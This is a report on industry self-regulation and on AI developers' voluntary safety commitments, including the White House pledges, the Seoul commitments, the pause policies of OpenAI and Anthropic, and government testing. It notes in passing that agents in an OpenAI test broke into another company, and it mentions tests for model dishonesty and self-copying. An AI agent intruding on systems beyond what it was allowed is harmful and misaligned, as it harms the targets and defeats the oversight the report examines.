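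Critics had long said that the programme needed independent checks. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, recount that a campaign group called 192 members' facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry, but when the group repeated the calls two years later, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

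In 2002 the association approved mandatory certification by outside auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005. Every member had to complete a first audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested whether third-party certification reduced emissions. It used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same period. Certification had no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either, in a sample of 1,136 facilities. These results don't exclude a small benefit, but they give little support to the idea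 that adding auditors would make voluntary programs effective.

Part of the reason is probably what the auditors checked. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, they certified a company's management system, meaning its procedures for setting and tracking environmental goals, and not its level of emissions. A plant could therefore pass the audit and pollute as much as before. A second possible reason given in the draft is that laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, which left less for certification to add.

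Certification has worked better elsewhere. Two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care modelled its certificate on that standard. One difference is that plants generally choose to seek ISO 14001, whereas the chemical association required every member to be certified, including those that had joined mainly for appearances.

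### Peer inspection in nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of self-regulation that works. US utilities founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. Claims Journal (2010) reported that a panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter had recommended such a body. No statute created it, and the utilities fund it.

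Each utility had a direct financial interest in how the others ran their plants, because under the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, operators share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the government regulator, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that Three Mile Island made the industry notice the shared risk. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but he thinks a plant without it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

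INPO sends teams that include experienced plant operators to inspect each plant. Slides for a Stanford talk by Ellis, a former head of the institute, list how it puts pressure on plants: inspectors write in tough language and give numerical grades, chief executives attend the debriefings, and the results can affect a plant's insurance rates. The grades are confidential, which may make inspectors and staff more candid but prevents the public from checking whether a bad grade had any consequences.

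The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to give the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They cite Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". When a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore oil drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, its co-chairman said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

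The shutdown is good evidence that the arrangement constrained at least one operator. The wider safety record is much harder to interpret. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) says that every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member of INPO and that the country has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. Industry testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in 2009 stated that radiation from a US commercial plant had not injured any member of the public in over 50 years. But more than 20 of those years came before INPO existed, so that record doesn't show what the institute added.

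The NRC also changed its rules after the accident, and utilities overhauled their training and maintenance. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works at INPO, gives the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit" for the improvement and names several other organisations that helped. There is also no comparison group of non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger remark in their working paper on Responsible Care that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to join such programmes at about the same time, which makes the effect difficult to isolate. Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He may well be right, but he based that judgement on a close study of how the institute worked, not on a comparison with non-members.

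That universal membership may not last. Camacho reported in April 2026 that several nuclear start-ups were balking at joining.

### When companies keep their own promises

Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and significantly less likely when they had a poor history of compliance.

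Short and Toffel also found that facilities followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. This seems to conflict with the argument that restraint needs penalties, and with King's view in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. Both findings could be true. A company that makes a promise to escape a specific punishment has little reason to keep it once the threat has passed, while steady inspection of a whole industry gives every company a reason to keep its word. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

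King's other two conditions are impartial checks on compliance and a forum where members can revise the rules. King and Lenox add that "informed outsiders" should do the checking. An outsider has less reason to go easy on a member or to use penalties against a rival, but can do little without detailed knowledge of the company. The chemical industry's certification shows that such checks aren't enough when the standard requires too little.

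### What would carry over to AI developers

The most encouraging similarity is the small number of companies. Rees thought it helped INPO that the nuclear industry had few operators, and frontier AI has even fewer developers. AI developers also share a reputation to some extent, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. After the Hugging Face break-in, the calls for mandatory testing covered other developers as well as OpenAI.

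INPO's relationship with the NRC could also carry over to AI, and it would help with the antitrust problem. INPO could hand its findings to the NRC, which had the power to act on them, so it did not have to rely on its own penalties. An AI equivalent would need a regulator able to stop a training run or a release, and staff who understood the evidence. Shared liability would also need legislation, since a federal law made nuclear operators pay for one another's accidents.

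Competition is a large difference between nuclear power and AI. Rees noted that government regulation had reduced economic competition between nuclear utilities, so one utility lost little by telling another how it had fixed a fault. AI developers compete for the same customers, and telling a rival about a safety problem may reveal how a model works or when it will be ready.

The chemical industry took five and a half years from approving outside certification to completing the first round, longer than the time between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the end of 2026. An AI standard that took as long would describe models that developers had stopped building.

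The 1974 moratorium was quick, but it relied on a list of experiments that biologists could recognise before starting them. AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it during or after training. A cap on computing power would be closer to the biologists' list, because developers know in advance how much they plan to use. The NIH enforced its guidelines through research funding, which would be a weaker lever on frontier developers because they get most of their money from investors and customers, much like the private firms that the guidelines did not reach.

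An AI arrangement would also be harder to evaluate than Responsible Care. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because federal law required both members and non-members to report their emissions, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. With AI, outsiders still depend largely on developers' own accounts. If every frontier developer joins the same arrangement, researchers will also have no comparison group, as is the case in nuclear power.

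## The White House voluntary commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden and seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced the first major promises that AI companies had made to a government. Like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, the promises described good practices and left each company to judge its own progress. Biden's administration had consulted 20 other governments about them, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the announcement.

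Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. Most of these later signatories were not frontier developers; Adobe, for example, makes design software.

### What the text covers and leaves out

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. They differ in how easily an outsider can check them:

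- Anyone can check three of them largely from public material. The companies promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, for instance with a watermark. They also promised to report publicly on what new models can do and how they performed in safety tests, and to reward outsiders who report flaws.
- Three concern work that happens inside a company or in private. These are red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, sharing information about dangers with other companies and governments, and protecting unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal staff.
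- Two are so broad that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them. One is to prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The other is to develop AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

None of the eight commitments specifies a test result at which a company would have to stop. If a company found that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would keep its promise by running the test and publishing as much about it as was responsible, and it could then release the model. The commitments applied immediately but set no deadline for a working watermark or a reward scheme. They carried no penalty, and nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance.

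The detailed promise on red-teaming covers "major public releases", so it would not have applied to the unreleased research model involved in the July 2026 break-in.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it notable that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models. But the July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, those commitments would not cover any of the models a company released while it was still catching up.

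The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the company's previous best, which is a wider scope for companies behind the frontier. It also added qualifications to the red-teaming commitment, which has to consider weapons, hacking and similar dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and has to be consistent with the company's contractual obligations.

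The administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of compliance. It divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, and scores 16 companies one or zero on each. The scores are based only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

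Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, so the agreement is only moderate. The whole team then discussed the items the two had scored differently until it reached a decision. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple scored lowest, at 13.3 percent, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off date, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

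The researchers gave OpenAI 25 of the rubric's 30 points, judging it mainly on o1, its flagship model at the time.

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | What was missing | Average of all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | Nothing | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | Nothing | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | Evidence of a programme to detect insider threats | 23% |
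| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | Nothing | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | Nothing | 92% |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | A full account of the model's limitations; a list of appropriate uses | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Evidence of an empowered trust and safety team | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | A broad enough effort to educate the public about AI | 35% |

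On model weights, for example, OpenAI earned one point for describing secure research environments and another for an internal service that controls access to the weights. It did not earn the third because the researchers found no public evidence of an insider-threat programme.

Every indicator counts equally, so the total is a poor guide to how well a company controls the most serious dangers. Failing to list appropriate uses lowers the score as much as having no defence against a disloyal employee. A company that did no red-teaming and left its weights unprotected could still score 80 percent, the same as Anthropic.

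The rubric is also too strict on one promise. The commitments let a company either set up a new reward scheme for reporting flaws or add its AI systems to an existing one. Wang and colleagues made these two separate indicators, so Google and Meta got half marks for doing one of them. If either is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept this promise, and the average score for it rises from 34 to 50 percent.

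Some other scores are generous. Eight companies got all four watermarking points by default because their flagship models did not produce audio or images. Without such default points, the share of indicators satisfied across all companies falls from 53 to about 50 percent.

### Model weights, and what silence means

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. In the detailed scores, they averaged 22.9 percent and ten scored zero. Those scores give Palantir full marks by default, because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. Changing Palantir's score to zero produces the figures in the paper's abstract, an average of 17 percent with eleven companies on zero. Excluding Palantir gives an average of about 18 percent for the remaining 15 companies. Only five companies had published evidence of meeting any part of the commitment: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and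 OpenAI.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they did, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements from potential thieves. Google scored zero for storing its weights securely, although it runs a large cloud business and presumably takes some precautions. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no points for them because it had not shown that they covered the required kinds of risk.

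But secrecy probably isn't the whole explanation. For each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one frontier developer met it with public evidence, so companies can evidently disclose something without giving much help to a thief. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme. Meta said it intended to set up insider-threat detection but offered no evidence that it had.

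A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either, because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own accounts and gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

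The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned up to two points for information sharing, but that explains less than 7 percentage points of the gap. The July signatories averaged 69.0 percent, against 44.6 percent for the September ones, but this comparison largely repeats the first, since every July signatory except Inflection belonged to the Forum by the end of 2024. Inflection scored 36.7 percent, below the September average. It is only one company, but its score suggests that signing early did not do much by itself. The other six may have had more staff working on safety and more published material to find.

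### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110*, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made parts of two of the voluntary commitments legally binding. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the federal government how they protected the weights and how the models performed in red-teaming. Until official guidance on testing was ready, companies had to include the results of any tests they had done on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

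The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce was to replace them with more carefully considered definitions.

Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a training run would reach the reporting threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs don't achieve the theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the run would take about 29 days.

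A company that crossed the threshold only had to file a report. It could use ten times as much computing power, submit its test results and release the model, however bad the results were. The order still went further than the commitments in one respect, because it entitled the government to information about security and testing that companies were reluctant to publish. Anything companies reported confidentially would not have counted in the study by Wang and colleagues.

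President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. He cancelled it along with 77 other orders and memoranda in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which gives no reason specific to AI. Biden had been able to issue the order just over three months after the first companies signed the commitments because he did not need a vote in Congress, and Trump could revoke it without one for the same reason. The voluntary commitments outlasted the order, at least on paper, because no president had to renew them.

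In 2026 the White House returned to voluntary arrangements, with an order in June and an accord in September. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in the June order resemble those in Biden's order, but that the June order does not require licensing.

### Whether the commitments constrained anyone

Sixteen companies signed the commitments, but most did not publish all the documents they had promised. All 16 publicly described their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. Only five published safety evaluations that covered severe dangers, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and only five published the results of adversarial testing.

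There is some evidence of the third step, a change in practice. The companies had promised to establish or join a forum for developing safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month. The timing suggests a connection, though they may already have been planning it. The companies changed less in how they shared information with governments. Wang and colleagues awarded the point for this only to OpenAI and Anthropic, for separate agreements that let a US government institute test their models.

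None of the 30 indicators covers the fourth step, delaying or stopping a training run or a release, because the companies hadn't promised to do this. The explanations published with the scores don't mention a delayed or cancelled release either. Wang and colleagues were not looking for one, so this is weak evidence that none occurred. But the commitments gave companies little reason to stop, since they set no conditions under which a company had to.

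Even the improvements in practice are hard to trace to the commitments. The researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed. They also accepted some older evidence. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a 2019 source, and Meta's point for work on society's greatest challenges rests on one from 2022. The scores therefore measure how closely a company's conduct matched the commitments, whether or not the commitments influenced it.

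Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the commitments. A comparison with developers that had not signed, such as xAI and Mistral, would have helped to separate what signatories did because of the commitments from what they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions about six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it.

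## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024

Unlike the White House commitments, the next major pledge set a condition under which a company had to stop. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to define in advance which risks would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

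The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Zhipu is a Chinese developer, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. Mistral and xAI had not signed the White House commitments. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later.

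### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, commits each company to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explains how it will keep its models below them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue only if it judges that safeguards will bring the remaining risk back below it. If no safeguards can do that, the company has to stop. Each company also had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

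The promise covers development as well as release, so it could in principle apply to a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the activity in the July 2026 break-in. The companies also affirmed a list of good practices that largely repeats the White House commitments, including red-teaming and helping users recognise AI-generated images.

But each company chooses its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its home government contributes to the thresholds only "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, shows that the results vary widely. xAI's framework covers events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions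 of dollars in economic losses. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds, but the companies did not have to wait for them.

The commitments also allow a company's "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve, as long as it publishes its reasons. The promise to stop is in paragraph IV, so read literally, the commitments let a company weaken that promise and still comply if it explains why. On a stricter reading, only the methods may change and the company must still aim to manage risk effectively, but that aim is too general to force anyone to stop.

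When the governments announced the promise to halt dangerous models, Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed it and added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Who published a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in its March edition, a few weeks after the Paris summit, and still twelve in its December edition. So almost every company either published by the deadline or soon after it, or did not publish at all. The following summary combines these counts with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which also lists the companies without a framework.

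| | Original 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing that qualifies | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

xAI is a borderline case, because it first published only a draft. The version in force in mid-2026 dates from 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

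The most recent check, by the Future of Life Institute, covered only nine companies and used evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework more than two years after signing. Zhipu's chief executive has, however, signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman said in the original announcement that the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in Paris, but METR lists no framework for Inflection.

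A company could publish a framework and still break part of its promise. On 19 February 2025 the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most signatories had not fully kept theirs. Its press release, carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Mistral, as well as Meta and xAI, which had both published something.

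In METR's December comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds. Nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments required all 20 signatories to be ready to halt either one.

Even this count is generous. Nvidia is in the development column because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but it doesn't say when that would be. xAI set numerical limits, but one of them allows a model to be released if it is dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether models lie.

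The Paris deadline probably caused companies to write frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and there were twelve by March 2025. It is less clear how much signing itself mattered. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, seven had signed, and five of those had published frameworks. The two that had not signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had no frameworks. But all five companies that published are American or belong to an American company, so the pattern could equally reflect pressure from American customers, staff and legislators.

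### How OpenAI's framework reaches a decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks model abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help.

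To check whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses a request. It uses the highest settings and the best available software tools, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. The company treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since later tools may let it do more.

If the model has reached a threshold, staff work out how the planned release could lead to the harm and choose safeguards for each route, specifying how well each safeguard has to work and how to measure that. At the High level, the safeguards have to be in place before release. At the Critical level, they also have to be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. Under the framework, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

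Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees its decisions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The person who can order a halt is also the person most responsible for the company's commercial success. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the power to override the advisory group.

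### How the promises to pause changed

In the same April 2025 revision, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability protects people less once it is available elsewhere. That is often true, but the Seoul text makes no such exception, and OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met.

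Anthropic changed its promise more fundamentally. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first such framework. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still wrote that if a model in training became too capable for the security in place, "we will pause training" until it had implemented the stricter standard.

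The third version took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement:

- Tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but did not prove it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
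- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels may be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

These stem from a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that a developer that paused alone would also lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

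Part of the pledge remains in an appendix to the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to delay such a model until its own measures are at least as good.

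Anthropic therefore promises no delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is when its competitors' behaviour is most likely to push it into taking risks. The second situation is also hard to establish, because it requires strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

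The promises also take effect only at a high threshold. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress, which Anthropic defines as doubling the usual rate. If effective training resources normally grew ninefold in a year, they would have to grow about 81-fold that year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition isn't met if AI research tools only offset a slowdown from other causes.

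The revision has some merit. The game-theoretic argument for conditional restraint is sound, and Anthropic explained its change in public, as the Seoul text requires. It also promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. A further revision in April 2026 made clear that Anthropic might pause in other situations too, and under the current text it "would strongly consider" doing so. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals carried on, had "not yet arisen" when it gave up its unconditional promise.

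The Future of Life Institute found that Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it has a position in this debate, but the texts of the Anthropic and OpenAI policies support its finding about those two companies. Google's 2025 framework, as excerpted by METR, includes a loose standard under which security for a dangerous model can count as adequate if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities. If every developer adopted this standard, none would have to improve its security.

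OpenAI is rewriting its framework again, as Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August 2026 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Financial Times had just reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI adopts that as a rule, it will be stricter than the 2025 framework in one important way, because training would need a justification even when no test had shown that the model was dangerous.

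### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke the Seoul commitments concerned safety documentation rather than a risk threshold. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental. About three weeks later, it published a model card summarising the model's abilities and safety tests. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating its commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

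Both sides could find support in the text. The signatories promised to report publicly on what their models can do, to be open about how they put the commitments into practice, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk. But the text sets no deadline for any of this, does not mention experimental releases, and allows companies to withhold commercially sensitive details. The critics had a good case that publishing safety results weeks after millions of people could use a model defeats much of the purpose, but their claim that Google had broken a specific rule was weaker, and no authority existed to settle it.

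### Whether a threshold has ever led to a halt

Thresholds have led companies to add safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. For them, it developed classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that its models had passed the threshold. Anthropic says the policy made it build better defences than it otherwise would have, which is good evidence of a change in practice.

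However, Anthropic also narrowed the security part of ASL-3 that same month. The standard had already excluded threats from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and from 14 May it excluded threats from all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting round the model's safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that works on the public version than through theft. That may be right, but a company that can change the standard just as it takes effect is less constrained than the word "required" suggests.

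OpenAI's restriction of Astra has come closer to a halt than any other case. It began on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Security Buzz's *OpenAI Can't Rule Out Astra Has Reached Critical Cyber Capability* reported that OpenAI had paused internal activities until it could add stronger safeguards. The pause can't have covered all internal activities, since reinforcement learning on Astra-class models continued at about two fifths of its previous level.

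OpenAI then expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which Constantin reported would require about 20 percent more computing power. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. The company restricted access to its most powerful hacking tools. It also warned that the general version's safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have risked annoying paying customers in this way just for appearances.

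Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The highest level in OpenAI's framework had delayed the model by at most 27 days, counting from the first announcement. The exact delay is unclear because OpenAI had not given a release date. The release was consistent with the Seoul commitments if the safeguards were good enough, because companies had promised to stop only when safeguards could not reduce the risk. But OpenAI made that judgement itself, less than two months after agents in one of its tests had broken into another company.

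Astra therefore counts as an altered and perhaps delayed release, the fourth step of the test, but not as a halt to development. OpenAI cited its framework as a reason at the time, which is better evidence of cause than any White House signatory provided. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented the threshold and the Hugging Face break-in together as grounds for stronger safeguards, and a few weeks later the company paused some of its most advanced work after a separate incident.

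The link to the Seoul commitments is weaker still. Anthropic published its policy eight months before the summit, and OpenAI published its own five months before. These two companies provide the clearest cases of a threshold changing what a company did, and both might well have acted the same way without the summit. The commitments mostly led other companies to write frameworks, and the public record contains no comparable case from those companies. Anthropic believes the early frameworks also helped shape the laws in California, New York and the European Union that now require such documents.

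Some restrictions are hard to connect to any threshold. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws, and the company initially withheld it from general release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer has a threshold for hacking, although a separate document it wrote to comply with the new laws does. In June 2026 the company released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security. The order relied on export-control law, and Anthropic's own framework had allowed the release.

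## Government testing of models before release in the United States and Britain

Until the order that took Fable 5 off the market, the US and British governments had tested frontier models only with their developers' consent. The order did not enforce any promise Anthropic had made. It came ten days after President Trump signed another that described government testing as voluntary.

### The first testing agreements

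On 2 November 2023, the day after the countries at the Bletchley Park summit issued the Bletchley Declaration, a smaller group met there to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Under the text, outsiders would test models both before and after release. But no company promised to hand over a particular model, meet a deadline or wait for the results. The UK government nevertheless presented the agreement as a move away from letting companies decide alone whether their models were safe.

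Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its early access to unreleased models was uneven. Time's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), in an extract carried by DiscountMags, reported that the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As many as 13 tests may therefore have come too late to affect a launch. Some tests were meant for models that were already public, including an April 2024 exercise described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). That exercise examined the models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, how well their safeguards held, and how far they could act on their own.

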